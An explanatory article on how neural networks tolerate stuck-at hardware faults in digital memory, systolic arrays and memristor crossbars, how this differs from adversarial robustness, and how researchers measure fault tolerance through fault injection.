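# Neural networks with stuck weights: how they tolerate hardware faults, and how this differs from adversarial robustness

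## Weights, hardware faults and adversarial inputs: the basic ideas

An artificial neural network is a program that computes its answers using learned numbers called weights, from thousands in a small network to hundreds of billions in a large language model. The weights sit in a chip's memory and circuits multiply them, so a flaw in the silicon can change the network's answers even when the software is correct. Fault tolerance is how well a network keeps its normal behaviour on flawed hardware. Adversarial robustness is how well it keeps giving right answers when someone alters its inputs to cause mistakes. Researchers often use "robustness" for both.

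### Weights, layers and training

A network consists of simple units. Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, and adds up the products. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) describes a brain-inspired version in which the unit fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. Most current networks pass the sum through some other simple function. A layer is a group of units that do this side by side, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

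Suppose a unit receives the inputs 0.5, 2 and 1, and its weights are 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1. The products are 0.4, −0.6 and 0.1, which add up to −0.1. If the unit passes on positive sums and turns negative ones into zero (a common choice), it outputs 0. If a defect makes the second weight read as zero, the sum becomes 0.5, and so does the output. Whether this error changes the network's final answer depends on the rest of the network. The answer may stay the same because the next layer gives this unit very little weight, or because the other units' outputs support the correct answer by a wide enough margin.

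Training sets a neural network's weights, usually starting from random values. The training program runs examples through the network, and a loss function turns the errors into a single number that grows as the answers get worse. For each weight, the program computes the gradient, which is how fast and in which direction the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise describes training on labelled examples as minimising a loss. Computing the answers is called the forward pass, and computing the gradients is called the backward pass. A training run repeats both many thousands of times. Afterwards the weights normally stay fixed, and the network runs only the forward pass.

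Training normally relies on the memory returning the value the program last wrote. When a weight is stuck, the program computes the gradient and stores an adjusted value, but the memory still returns the old one. The other weights continue to change in response to a loss that includes the stuck weight's effect, so training can sometimes compensate for the defect even though it cannot repair it.

### Stuck-at faults, and how long a fault lasts

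A stuck-at fault holds one point in a digital circuit at 0 or 1, whatever signal arrives there. The point may be in the logic that does the calculations or in a memory array (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-PRISM*). A bit stuck at 1 causes an error only when the correct value is 0, whereas a bit flip always changes the value.

Neural network researchers also apply the term to whole weights. Kulakov and colleagues simulate a broken connection by setting its weight to zero, as do Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*. This method is convenient, but Dangarikar and Merkel acknowledge that it leaves out analog noise and the fault patterns of particular devices.

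The "stuck-at" model is a simplification even at the level of circuits. Real defects include wires that touch and transistors that switch too slowly. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, chose the stuck-at model partly because commercial simulators generally do not support more accurate ones. They argue that the choice matters little, since errors from most local defects travel along the same paths through the circuit and so affect the output in similar ways. This argument is plausible but not backed by measurement, and they concede that the effects of some realistic defects may spread more widely.

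Faults also differ in how long they last. A table lamp with a burnt-out bulb has a permanent fault and never lights. A lamp with a loose wire has an intermittent fault, because the flaw is always there but shows only under some conditions, such as when somebody knocks the table. A lamp that flickers once when lightning hits the power line has had a transient fault, which leaves no damage.

Tyagi and colleagues trace permanent faults in chips to defects that factory tests miss, weak structures that fail early in use, and wear. A circuit that has become slightly too slow may give wrong results only at certain voltages or clock speeds, like the loose wire in the example. Transient faults come from outside the circuit. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) name neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from the chip's packaging as causes. These particles can leave enough charge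 in the circuit to flip a bit.

Researchers use the terms for fault types differently. Tyagi and colleagues treat an intermittent fault as a permanent defect whose effects appear only occasionally, while Kulakov and colleagues group it with transient faults as "temporary". Meta (2025), describing how it keeps its AI hardware reliable, uses "transient errors" for faults that depend on load or temperature, which most researchers would call intermittent.

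A permanent fault can cause intermittent errors. Vavelidou and colleagues simulated a processor and permanently set one of its control signals to 1. This signal marks a number as ready for use. The processor then did the same multiplication twice in a row. The first time, the number had not yet arrived from memory, so the processor used a zero and got the wrong product. By the second time, the number had arrived and the product was right.

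Their tests on real machines support this. Of the 100 defective servers they analysed, only one gave repeatable errors when they ran a single instruction in isolation. The rest needed longer sequences of instructions, sometimes whole programs. The method is designed to detect this kind of inconsistency, so the sample may exaggerate how common it is. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that every defective processor simply has one stuck bit.

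### A pinned weight and a faulty multiplier

A network can make errors because its memory holds the wrong value for a weight, or because a faulty arithmetic unit processes a correct weight. If the memory holds the wrong value for the 0.8 weight from the earlier example, the chip reads that value, such as 0 or 0.3, every time it looks the weight up. If the arithmetic unit is faulty, the chip reads 0.8 correctly but multiplies it wrongly.

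A stuck weight is wrong by the same amount for every input, and the error enters the network only at that weight. A multiplier processes many weights in turn, so a defect in it can corrupt products throughout the network, though perhaps only for certain combinations of numbers. Stuck weights are much easier to describe, because a list of their positions and values is enough.

Data-centre chips also guard memory better than arithmetic. Their memory usually carries error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware detect a wrong bit and often repair it. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers lasting storage failures easier to catch and limits its experiments to errors in calculation. According to Tung and colleagues, detecting an arithmetic error by comparing two copies takes twice the computation, and correcting one by majority vote takes three times. Stuck weights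 are a greater concern on other hardware, such as the neuromorphic (brain-inspired) chips for small devices that Dangarikar and Merkel study, where a weight can stick because of a manufacturing flaw or because the device has degraded.

During training, a fault in a computing unit can leave a wrong weight in healthy memory. If the unit miscalculates a gradient, the program updates the weight by the wrong amount and stores the result. Tyagi and colleagues contrast this with an error in a unit's output, which the network uses once and discards. Later training steps can still correct a badly updated weight, which they can't do for a stuck one.

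Many hardware faults never affect the result at all. If the program multiplies the wrong value by zero, for instance, the error disappears. Tung and colleagues follow the Open Compute Project, an industry body, in sorting the outcomes of a fault:

- The output is unaffected.
- The hardware detects the error and repairs it.
- The hardware detects the error but cannot repair it.
- The output is wrong and nothing signals an error.

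The last of these, silent data corruption, describes an outcome, so the same stuck-at fault may cause it in one program and be harmless in another. It is especially troublesome in training because, as Xia and colleagues explain, the software goes on to use the corrupted value as if it were valid. The loss can look normal for a long time before it jumps, or the run can finish with a slightly worse model and no visible failure.

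### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In the standard example, the changes to an image's pixels are too small for a person to see, but the network gives the image a different label. NIST calls using such inputs against a trained model an evasion attack.

The attacker only needs to control the input, not the weights, though knowing the network makes the attack stronger. An attacker who knows the whole network can adapt the training method by holding the weights fixed, computing how the loss depends on each pixel, and slightly changing the pixels in the direction that increases the loss. An attacker without that knowledge can query the model and work from its outputs.

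Adversarial training is the most common defence. At each step, the training program creates adversarial examples against the current network, pairs them with the correct labels, and trains on them. Dangarikar and Merkel did this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. They let every pixel shift by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, in 40 small steps, and gave the altered and unaltered pictures equal importance in the loss. Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training and often reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. It also doesn't prove that a network is safe. NIST notes that defences in this field are mostly empirical, so a new kind of attack may defeat one that has worked so far.

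### Two properties with one name

Research on hardware faults and on adversarial inputs examines whether a small disturbance changes a network's answer. Both fields call resistance to the disturbance robustness, but a network with one kind may lack the other. A hardware fault stays in place for every input and usually has nothing to do with what would hurt the network most. An adversarial disturbance is confined to a single input on sound hardware, and somebody has chosen it because it hurts. In 2015, Kulakov and colleagues called the confusion of fault tolerance with robustness to noisy inputs "a common misunderstanding", and adversarial inputs differ from hardware faults even more than noise does. This leaves open how far the two properties overlap and whether work on one helps or harms the other.

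Two networks can be equally robust to an adversarial attack but differ in how well they tolerate a stuck weight. Suppose one network computes its score from a single input of 1 with a weight of 10, and another from ten inputs of 1 with a weight of 1 each. An attacker who can lower every input by 0.1 reduces both scores from 10 to 9, so the networks are equally robust to this attack. But if one weight in each network is stuck at zero, the first network's score drops from 10 to 0, while the second's drops only to 9.

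Real networks are far less tidy, but Dangarikar and Merkel did find a trade-off between the two properties in a network that reads digits. Adversarial training made the network resist altered images, but it then began to lose accuracy with a smaller share of its weights stuck at zero than the ordinarily trained version did. They tested one small network in five runs, and the results varied widely between runs, so this is better evidence that the trade-off can happen than of how large it is.

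### Defective chips in service

Engineers can no longer rely on the factory to catch defective processors. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate from Google's data centres that about 5,000 chips in every million have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, while the industry expects at most 100 to 500. About 1,000 in every million silently corrupt data. Across eleven hardware platforms, that rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, with no clear improvement in newer generations. They regard these counts as a lower bound.

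Faulty chips pass factory tests partly because testing time is limited. More than several minutes of testing per chip is often too expensive, while longer tests that imitate real workloads can take hours. Some chips also pass because they still work correctly when tested. Meta describes devices that start to fail computational checks only after months of use. On one of Google's large platforms, testing before the machines entered service found 12% of the defective ones. The rest were found in service, including a tenth of the total that were found only through checks that software teams had built into their own programs.

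Faults in these chips are not very rare. Mitra and colleagues inserted checks into thousands of training workloads on AI accelerators, the processors built for neural networks. Accelerators with known defects produced wrong outputs at a median rate of about one per 1,100 hours of checking, or roughly one every six weeks. Large training runs last weeks to months and use many processors at once. Tyagi and colleagues cite 16,000 for one version of Meta's Llama 3. If one device in a thousand were defective, a cluster of that size would contain about 16 defective devices before any screening.

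Meta also gives a figure of about one device per thousand, as do Vavelidou and colleagues. The two figures are not independent, because Vavelidou and colleagues take theirs from the reports of large data-centre operators, including Google and Meta. The figure also covers every defect that silently corrupts data, whether in memory, arithmetic or control circuits, so it is not an estimate of how many chips hold a weight at a fixed value.

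## How a hardware defect fixes the value of a weight

How much a defect changes a weight depends on how the chip represents numbers and on the value being stored. The same broken memory cell can change a weight of 0.03 to −1.25 but leave a different weight unchanged. In digital memory, a defect usually affects one bit of a weight. A faulty arithmetic unit affects every weight that passes through it. In a memristor crossbar, the device that stores a weight also does the multiplication, and a single bad device can eliminate half of the weight's range.

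### Physical causes

Missed manufacturing defects, early failures and wear take different physical forms in digital circuits and in memristors. In a digital circuit, a bad connection can leave a value stuck. A wire that touches the power supply reads as 1 whatever signal the circuit sends along it, and a wire that touches ground reads as 0. A manufacturer that finds such a fault can scrap the chip, but Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* that scrapping every chip with a permanent fault lowers the yield, the share of usable chips. That loss is one reason to ask whether a neural network could run on a faulty chip.

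Memristors have their own weaknesses. A memristor is a device whose conductance (how easily it lets current through) changes under a strong electrical pulse and then stays at the new value. Most of the neural network studies use resistive memory (RRAM or ReRAM), which has a thin oxide layer between two metal electrodes. According to *Locally rewritable codes for resistive memories* (2016), a high-voltage pulse first breaks down the oxide and forms a conductive filament between the electrodes. Later pulses lower the conductance by breaking the filament or raise it by rebuilding the filament.

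If the filament grows too wide, the breaking pulse no longer has enough power to cut it, and the cell sticks at high conductance (stuck-on). A cell can also stick at low conductance (stuck-off), for instance because the oxygen vacancies that make up the filament have permanently retreated. The first forming pulse can damage the cell if the circuit doesn't limit its power enough, and so can ordinary programming. *Resistive Neural Hardware Accelerators* (2021) attributes stuck-on cells to excess current while raising the conductance and stuck-off cells to excess current while lowering it. It adds that some cells stick at conductances in between.

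The wiring around the cells can also fail. *Defects, Fault Modeling, and Test Development Framework for RRAMs* models bad contacts and connections as unwanted resistors, but uses a separate model for defects from the forming step because they change the device itself. Cells also wear out after a limited number of writes. Wen, Zhang and Yang note in *ReNEW* that training uses up these writes quickly because it updates the weights so often. Wear matters much less in a chip that only runs a finished network, since such a chip writes each weight once or a few times.

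### A stuck bit in digital memory

To save space, many networks store each weight as an 8-bit whole number and multiply it by a quantization scale to get the real value. The usual format is two's complement, in which the top bit counts as −128 and the others count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number +3 is 00000011, and with a scale of 0.01 it represents a weight of 0.03. The table shows how one stuck bit changes this weight.

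| Defect | Bits the chip reads | Whole number | Real weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 00000011 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Top bit stuck at 1 | 10000011 | −125 | −1.25 |
| Next bit stuck at 1 | 01000011 | 67 | 0.67 |
| Lowest bit stuck at 1 | 00000011 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Lowest bit stuck at 0 | 00000010 | 2 | 0.02 |

A stuck top bit has the opposite effect on negative numbers. The number −3 is 11111101, so a top bit stuck at 1 leaves it unchanged, while a top bit stuck at 0 turns it into +125. Trained weights tend to cluster around zero, and in two's complement the high bits of a small number are all copies of its sign bit. A high bit stuck at 1 therefore leaves small negative weights unchanged but changes small positive ones by a large amount.

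*High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Kundu, Soyyiğit and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the resulting error. If the stuck bit is worth 2^k, the unit's sum is wrong by 2^k times the weight's input. The error is positive when a 1 has replaced a 0, negative when a 0 has replaced a 1, and zero when the stuck value was already correct. For the top bit in two's complement, the signs swap because that bit counts as a negative number. In the example, the bit worth 64 is stuck at 1 and adds 0.64 to the weight, so an input of 2 makes the sum wrong by 1.28.

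The error can still disappear later, when the network sets a negative sum to zero or rounds the result. Kundu and colleagues calculated how often it survives in a very small simulated chip with 4-bit weights. The higher the position of the stuck bit, the more likely a wrong output was. The chance also rose with the number of layers, because each layer ran on the same faulty hardware.

A single stuck bit can change a floating-point weight by far more than the maximum of 1.28 in the 8-bit example. The standard 32-bit format has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and the exponent bits store the exponent plus 127. A weight of 0.5 is 2 to the power −1, so its exponent bits hold 126, or 01111110. If the top exponent bit is stuck at 1, the chip reads 11111110, which is 254, and the weight becomes 2 to the power 127, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The 16-bit format float16 has only five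 exponent bits, so the same defect turns 0.5 into 32,768, which is still far too large for a weight.

The top exponent bit is already 0 in every number smaller than 2, including nearly all weights in a typical network, so sticking it at 0 rarely changes anything. In *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults*, Ait Alama, Sakpal and colleagues (2024) simulated single stuck bits in four image-recognition networks and three floating-point formats. Exponent bits stuck at 1 were among the worst faults they tried, while exponent bits stuck at 0 mostly raised the error rate by less than 1% of its original value. They attribute the small effect to the normalisation of weights and activations (the outputs that units pass on), which keeps the numbers small. Stuck fraction bits had little effect in most positions, as expected, since even the highest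 fraction bit stuck at 1 only turns 0.5 into 0.75.

The fault rate per weight can be much higher than the fault rate per bit. If 1% of bits are faulty, independently of each other, the chance that all eight bits of an 8-bit weight are sound is 0.99⁸, or 92.3%, so 7.7% of these weights contain at least one faulty bit. For 32-bit weights, the figure is 27.5%. Some faulty bits are stuck at the correct value and change nothing. If each faulty bit has an even chance of this, about 3.9% of the 8-bit weights end up with a wrong value. Faults are not always independent, however. A broken line that takes out a whole row of memory cells concentrates the faulty bits in fewer weights and damages each of them more.

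### A faulty element in a grid of multipliers

Many AI accelerators multiply matrices on a systolic array, a grid of processing elements in which each element exchanges data only with its neighbours. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which Zhang and colleagues used as their model, has a 256 × 256 grid, or 65,536 elements. The chip first loads one weight into each element. The inputs then travel along the rows while running sums travel down the columns. Each element multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to the sum from above, and passes the result to the element below. Each column's finished sum comes out at the bottom.

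A weight matrix of 1,024 × 1,024 does not fit on this grid, so the chip cuts it into 16 tiles of 256 × 256 and processes them in turn. Each tile puts one weight on each element, so a faulty element handles 16 of the matrix's weights. In Zhang and colleagues' description, the weight from input j to output i goes to row (j mod 256) and column (i mod 256). Counting from zero, the element in row 5 and column 9 serves inputs 5, 261, 517 and 773 for outputs 9, 265, 521 and 777. If that element is faulty, those four outputs each receive four products that may be wrong, and the layer's other 1,020 outputs receive none.

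The affected share of the weights, 16 in 1,048,576, equals the share of faulty elements, one in 65,536. Tiling a large matrix therefore doesn't raise the fault rate, but it repeats the fault at regular intervals in every layer that runs on the grid. A small layer may be unaffected. One with ten outputs, for example, uses only ten columns, so a stuck weight in any other column has no effect on it.

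In convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, a fault affects larger blocks of weights. In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues use, all the weights of a filter that link one input channel to one output channel go to the same element, so a 3 × 3 filter puts nine weights there. The third convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network they tested, has 256 input channels and 384 output channels. A faulty element would affect either 9 or 18 weights in that layer, depending on the element's column.

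How much harm the element does depends on which part of it is broken. Ait Alama and colleagues compare three places:

- A stuck bit in the register that holds the weight affects only that element's own product.
- A stuck bit on the link to the right corrupts the input for every element further along the row, and so reaches many outputs at once.
- A stuck bit on the link downwards corrupts the running sum, including the correct work of all the elements above.

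Strictly speaking, only a defect in the register is a stuck weight. Kundu and colleagues found that if a bit in the adding circuit is stuck at 1, the element can send a false value down its column even when it is idle, so small layers do not always avoid the effects of this kind of defect.

Zhang and colleagues simulated stuck-at faults inside the arithmetic circuits of the whole grid and ran a speech-recognition network on it. With four faulty elements, the network's accuracy fell from 74.13% to 39.69%, even though four elements handle only about 740 of its roughly 12 million weights, or 0.006%. Accuracy fell so far because the stuck bits were often high-order bits of an element's output, where they produced sums far larger than any a fault-free network would compute. Setting the affected weights to zero in software would not have fixed this because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a faulty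 element loaded with a zero can still corrupt the sum that passes through it. Their remedy therefore adds a hardware path around the element.

### A stuck device in a memristor crossbar

A memristor crossbar receives its inputs as voltages on its rows, and each memristor passes a current equal to the voltage times its conductance. The currents in each column add up to a unit's weighted sum.

Conductance is never negative, but weights often are. Designers therefore commonly store each weight as the difference between two devices, as in *Compact Device Models for FinFET and Beyond* (2020):

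w = b(G⁺ − G⁻)

Here G⁺ and G⁻ are the two conductances, and b is a constant that converts conductance into weight. Suppose each device can have any conductance from 0 to 100 microsiemens (µS) and b is 0.01 per µS. The pair can then represent any weight from −1 to 1. The usual way to store 0.3 is to set G⁺ to 30 µS and G⁻ to 0, and the usual way to store −0.3 is to swap the two values.

If G⁺ sticks at its maximum of 100, the weight becomes 0.01 × (100 − G⁻). The pair can still represent every non-negative weight, from 0 when G⁻ is 100 to 1 when G⁻ is 0. To get 0.3, for example, the chip sets G⁻ to 70. A negative weight would need a G⁻ above 100 (130 for −0.3), so the closest the pair can come is zero. The table gives the outcome for each possible fault, first when the chip programs the healthy device as usual and then when it adjusts for the fault.

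| Stuck device | Weight meant to be 0.3 | Weight meant to be −0.3 | Range still within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| G⁺ stuck on | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 to 1 |
| G⁺ stuck off | 0 | −0.3 | −1 to 0 |
| G⁻ stuck on | −0.7 | −1.0 | −1 to 0 |
| G⁻ stuck off | 0.3 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

Stuck-on and stuck-off devices reduce the pair's range by the same amount, so they are equally harmful when the chip's fault map is known. When it isn't, stuck-on devices are much worse. The usual scheme sets at least one device of each pair to zero, so a stuck-off device often happens to hold the right value, while a stuck-on device is almost always far from it because most weights are small.

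The balance depends on how the designers encode the weights. Yuan, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving DNN Fault Tolerance using Weight Pruning and Differential Crossbar Mapping*, keep at least one device of each pair at its maximum instead of at zero. On the scale used above, 0.3 becomes 100 and 70. A stuck-on device therefore often already has the correct value, and the scheme needs no extra hardware. They designed it for chips on which stuck-on faults are more common, and it would presumably make errors worse on a chip with mostly stuck-off faults.

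Another encoding adds a constant to all the weights so that none is negative, which means each weight needs only one device instead of two. A stuck-off device then represents the most negative weight instead of zero. In a simulation by Yuan and colleagues, an image-recognition network lost much more accuracy with this encoding than with pairs of devices.

When both devices of a pair are stuck, the weight has a single fixed value. If they are stuck at the same conductance, high or low, their difference is zero, and so is the weight. *Stuck-at Faults in ReRAM Neuromorphic Circuit Array and their Correction* (2024) confirms this in simulations of damage to whole regions of a crossbar, where stuck-on and stuck-off regions had the same effect on accuracy. Setting a weight to zero, the common shortcut in fault studies, is an accurate model in this case.

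Real stuck devices are not all stuck at the exact ends of the conductance range. *Hardware-aware Training Techniques for Improving Robustness of Ex-Situ Neural Network Transfer* (2023) bases its fault model on measurements from five small crossbars with 320 devices in total. The devices stuck at high conductance were spread over a much wider range of values than those stuck at low conductance. Devices stuck at high conductance also disturb the summed current more, because they add more to it.

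### How many devices are stuck on real chips

The most widely quoted defect rates for memristors come from one early test chip. *RRAM defect modeling and failure analysis based on march test* (Chen et al., 2015) examined a 4-megabit hafnium-oxide memory and found that over-forming, a forming pulse that goes too far, led to stuck-at faults. Later papers quote two figures from this work, 1.75% and 9.04%. *FTT-NAS* (2020) gives them as the shares of cells with "SAF0" and "SAF1" faults, which add up to almost 11% of the chip's cells.

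Researchers disagree about what the labels SAF0 and SAF1 mean. Yuan and colleagues take the larger figure to be the stuck-on rate and conclude that stuck-on faults are 5.2 times as common as stuck-off ones. Xiong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-tolerance Mapping of Spiking Neural Networks to RRAM-based Neuromorphic Hardware*, use the labels the other way round. SAF0 is a cell stuck on, for example through over-forming, and SAF1 is a cell stuck off, for example because of a broken line. They put the ratio at roughly one to four. Quan, Fouda and colleagues (2022), in *Training-Free Stuck-At Fault Mitigation for ReRAM-Based Deep Learning Accelerators*, define 1 as stuck on and 0 as stuck off, so the label alone doesn't show which fault is meant. Xiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Drop-Connect as a Fault-Tolerance Approach for RRAM-based Deep Neural Network Accelerators*, agree with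 Xiong and colleagues that the 9.04% refers to cells that act like zeros, but they describe it as a share of all faults rather than of all cells.

Xiong and colleagues' reading seems more likely, because it ties each label to a physical cause, and over-forming is the cause that the test-chip study singles out. In their simulation of a small digit-reading network, making just 0.8% of the cells stuck on cut accuracy from 92.86% to 66.90%, while making 10% stuck off cut it only to 91.18%. Swapping the two percentages could therefore greatly understate or overstate the same chip's accuracy. The total of about 11% is safer to use than the split, though it describes a first attempt at a chip from more than a decade ago.

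On the 4-megabit test chip, short circuits between neighbouring lines produced distinctive failure patterns. Faults in such a pattern can hit many weights of the same unit, which seldom happens when faults are scattered uniformly at random. This casts doubt on the uniform scatter used in most simulations, although Xiong and colleagues say that real defects usually follow such a distribution.

*Fully Integrated Memristive Spiking Neural Network with Analog Neurons* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip with a crossbar of 128 × 24 memristors built on top of conventional circuits. The chip stores each weight in a pair of memristors and runs a spiking network, in which the units communicate through short pulses. Wang and colleagues counted a device as stuck off if its conductance stayed below 4 µS, on a chip whose working range reaches 150 µS. They measured 5.53% of devices as stuck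 off and rounded this to 6% in their simulations. If the faults fall independently, almost 11% of the pairs contain at least one stuck-off device.

On N-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits recorded as streams of pulses, the system reached 94.73% accuracy, compared with 98.29% for the same network in software. On a set of hand gestures, it reached 93.06%, compared with 98.26% in software. The stuck devices explain only part of these gaps. Working memristors also miss their target conductance, by about 5.5 µS on this chip, and the analog circuits that act as the network's units are imperfect too. In the gesture task, Wang and colleagues replaced one component at a time with an ideal version and attributed an average loss of 3.43 percentage points to the memristors as a whole and 3.19 to the unit circuits. The chip was too small for the whole network, so it held only the last layer's weights.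 A computer model based on measurements of the hardware, including its stuck devices, simulated the rest.

Wang and colleagues expect an industrial factory to produce far fewer stuck devices than their university cleanroom. Their best chip, which had a yield of 99.8%, provides some evidence for this. In their simulations of the gesture task, a chip with that yield loses 2.78 percentage points of accuracy when its working devices miss their conductance targets by 6 µS. With the same imprecision and 6% of the devices stuck off, accuracy stays just above 93%, which suggests that the additional stuck devices lower accuracy by about two points. At a yield of 99.8%, about one pair of devices in 250 would contain a bad device, compared with one in nine on the chip they tested.

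## How fault tolerance is measured

Researchers measure fault tolerance by fault injection, which means deliberately putting faults into a real or simulated system and comparing the network's outputs with and without them. They need this test because the number of stuck devices on a chip is not enough to predict how well a network will run on it. *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (Duddu, Pillai and colleagues, 2019) gives a strict definition, under which a network is fault tolerant to within ε if, for every input, its output with faults differs from its output without them by at most ε. Nobody can check every input and every fault, so researchers report an average or a count from a sample. Two teams can therefore get very different figures for the same network because they sampled different faults or counted different things.

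### One measurement, step by step

Suppose an engineer wants to know how well a digit-reading network with 100,000 weights, each an 8-bit number, would work with faulty memory. The engineer first chooses a fault model, a statement of what can break and how. Here, each of the 800,000 bits independently has a 0.1% chance of being stuck, with 0 and 1 equally likely. About 800 bits per chip will be stuck, and about 400 of those will be stuck at the correct value.

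The most doubtful assumption in this model is that faults are independent. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020) uses error measurements from memory chips running below their rated voltage, which saves energy but makes the weakest cells fail. The failures were scattered at random on one chip but ran along columns on another. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) reports that on one measured chip, most of the errors that turned a 0 into a 1 persisted over time, so those cells were in effect stuck at 1.

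The engineer then decides where to inject the faults. The easiest option is to edit the weights in software. *The Impact of Faults on DNNs*, by Malekzadeh, Rohbani and colleagues, does this with LeNet-5, a small network that reads digits. Their program copies the network, picks a random weight in a chosen layer, converts it to 32 bits, flips one of them, and writes the weight back. It then runs the test images and records the accuracy. To imitate a stuck bit, the program would set the bit to a fixed value instead of flipping it.

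To simulate a chip, Stutz and colleagues give every bit a random number between 0 and 1 and treat the bit as faulty if its number is no larger than the fault rate. Raising the rate from 0.1% to 1% then keeps the existing faults and adds new ones, so random differences between chips don't distort the accuracy curve. A new set of random numbers simulates another chip. Testing 100 chips on 10,000 images each gives a million predictions at each fault rate.

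The last step is to summarise the results, and a plain average can mislead. When Malekzadeh and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of a single weight, accuracy fell from 99% to about 10%. Flipping any of the other 31 bits had almost no effect on accuracy. If every weight behaved like this, a program that flipped each bit equally often would get a mean accuracy of about 96%, even though no single run had that accuracy.

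### Where to inject the faults

Editing weights is one of several options. They differ mainly in how much of the hardware they represent.

| Method | Realism | Speed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit simulation | Follows a fault through individual gates or registers | Half an hour to six hours for one layer on a complete simulated chip | Defects that don't behave like the chosen fault; most inputs, for lack of time |
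| Accelerator simulation or altered machine instructions | Shows which calculations use the broken part | Days for thousands of faults | Some timing effects and control signals |
| Software that edits weights | Changes only the stored numbers | Close to the network's normal speed | Which part of the chip handles which number; crashes |
| Faults programmed into running hardware | Uses real circuits | Faster than ordinary software on a desktop processor core | Any chip design other than the prototype |

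Zhang and colleagues used gate-level simulation in their TPU work, and Tyagi and colleagues simulated GPU circuits. Simulating circuits is accurate but often too slow to cover a whole design. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) examines a network that helps the Belle II particle physics experiment decide which collisions to record. Injecting one fault per run into each of the design's 211,245 signals would have taken about 488 days, even with many runs in parallel. The researchers instead injected several faults per run, at a far higher rate than real radiation causes, which makes it harder to tell which fault caused a failure.

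Combining circuit simulation with software injection can save most of this time. Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *ENFOR-SA*, needed 76 minutes to run one layer of an image-recognition network on a complete simulated chip with an 8 × 8 systolic array. Their tool simulates the circuits only for the tile of the matrix that the fault hits and runs everything else in ordinary software. On average, it is 6% slower than injection purely in software. But they designed it for transient faults, and the saving would be much smaller for a permanently faulty element, which affects every tile that passes through it.

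Engineers can also load the accelerator's design onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits they can reconfigure. In *Late Breaking Result* (2025), an FPGA accelerator with built-in fault injection ran an image-recognition network 2.5 times as fast as a single thread on a desktop processor. The researchers made 210 injections, setting one multiplier at a time to 0, 1 or −1, and found that some multipliers were more sensitive than others whichever value they used. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022) points out that such systems depend on a specific prototype and are hard to modify or enlarge.

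The choice of method can change the conclusion. Tonetto and colleagues compared circuit-level and software injection on ten image networks, using nearly 42 million transient faults. Software injection changed the network's answer in 2.98% of cases on average, compared with 0.55% for circuit-level injection. In the circuits, many errors disappear before they affect any value that software can access. The gap varied by network. Under software injection, the small image model DeiT-T looked almost four times as vulnerable as MobileNetV2, but under circuit-level injection it was slightly less vulnerable.

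Corrupting weights in software can also make faults look less harmful than they are. In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024) altered a GPU's instructions so that one bit of a register or calculating unit was always 0 or 1. These permanent faults gave wrong answers in up to 31% of runs, compared with at most 10% when weights were corrupted in software. Faults in registers also crashed up to 47.5% of the runs of one network, because a register may hold a memory address, while corrupting weights never caused a crash. For one network, three software protections appeared to make almost no difference when tested with corrupted weights, but two of them increased the share of wrong answers in the instruction-level tests.

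The instruction-level tests took about 96 hours on one GPU, and the weight-level tests took about three hours on six. Part of that difference comes from the extra GPUs.

These two comparisons give opposite results, probably because the faults last for different lengths of time. The circuits have a good chance of absorbing an error that lasts one clock cycle, but a stuck register bit can interfere with every instruction that uses the register. So no single correction factor can convert software results into hardware results. However, editing a weight in software does accurately model a stuck memory cell that holds part of that weight.

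### How many faults to inject

Even a small network has too many possible faults to test routinely. ResNet-20, an image-recognition network, has 268,346 weights of 32 bits, and each bit can stick at 0 or 1, which makes 17,174,144 single faults. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, tried them all, with 10,000 test images for each, and needed about 37 days. Most researchers inject a random sample instead and choose its size with a formula that *Statistical Fault Injection* (Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues, 2009) made standard in this field:

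n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)))

Here n is the number of faults to inject, N is the number of possible faults, e is the error margin, and p is the share of faults that cause a failure. The value of t is 1.96 for 95% confidence and about 2.58 for 99%. Since the experiment is meant to find p, researchers usually set it to 0.5 in the formula, which gives the largest sample.

For a margin of 1% at 95% confidence, t²p(1 − p) is 1.96² × 0.25, or 0.9604. Dividing this by e², which is 0.0001, gives 9,604, and n approaches this number as N grows. For the 17 million faults in ResNet-20 the formula gives 9,599, so the size of the network hardly affects the sample size. Halving the margin to 0.5% roughly quadruples the sample. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance*, accepted a margin of 2.5% and injected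 1,550 faults into each set of parameters.

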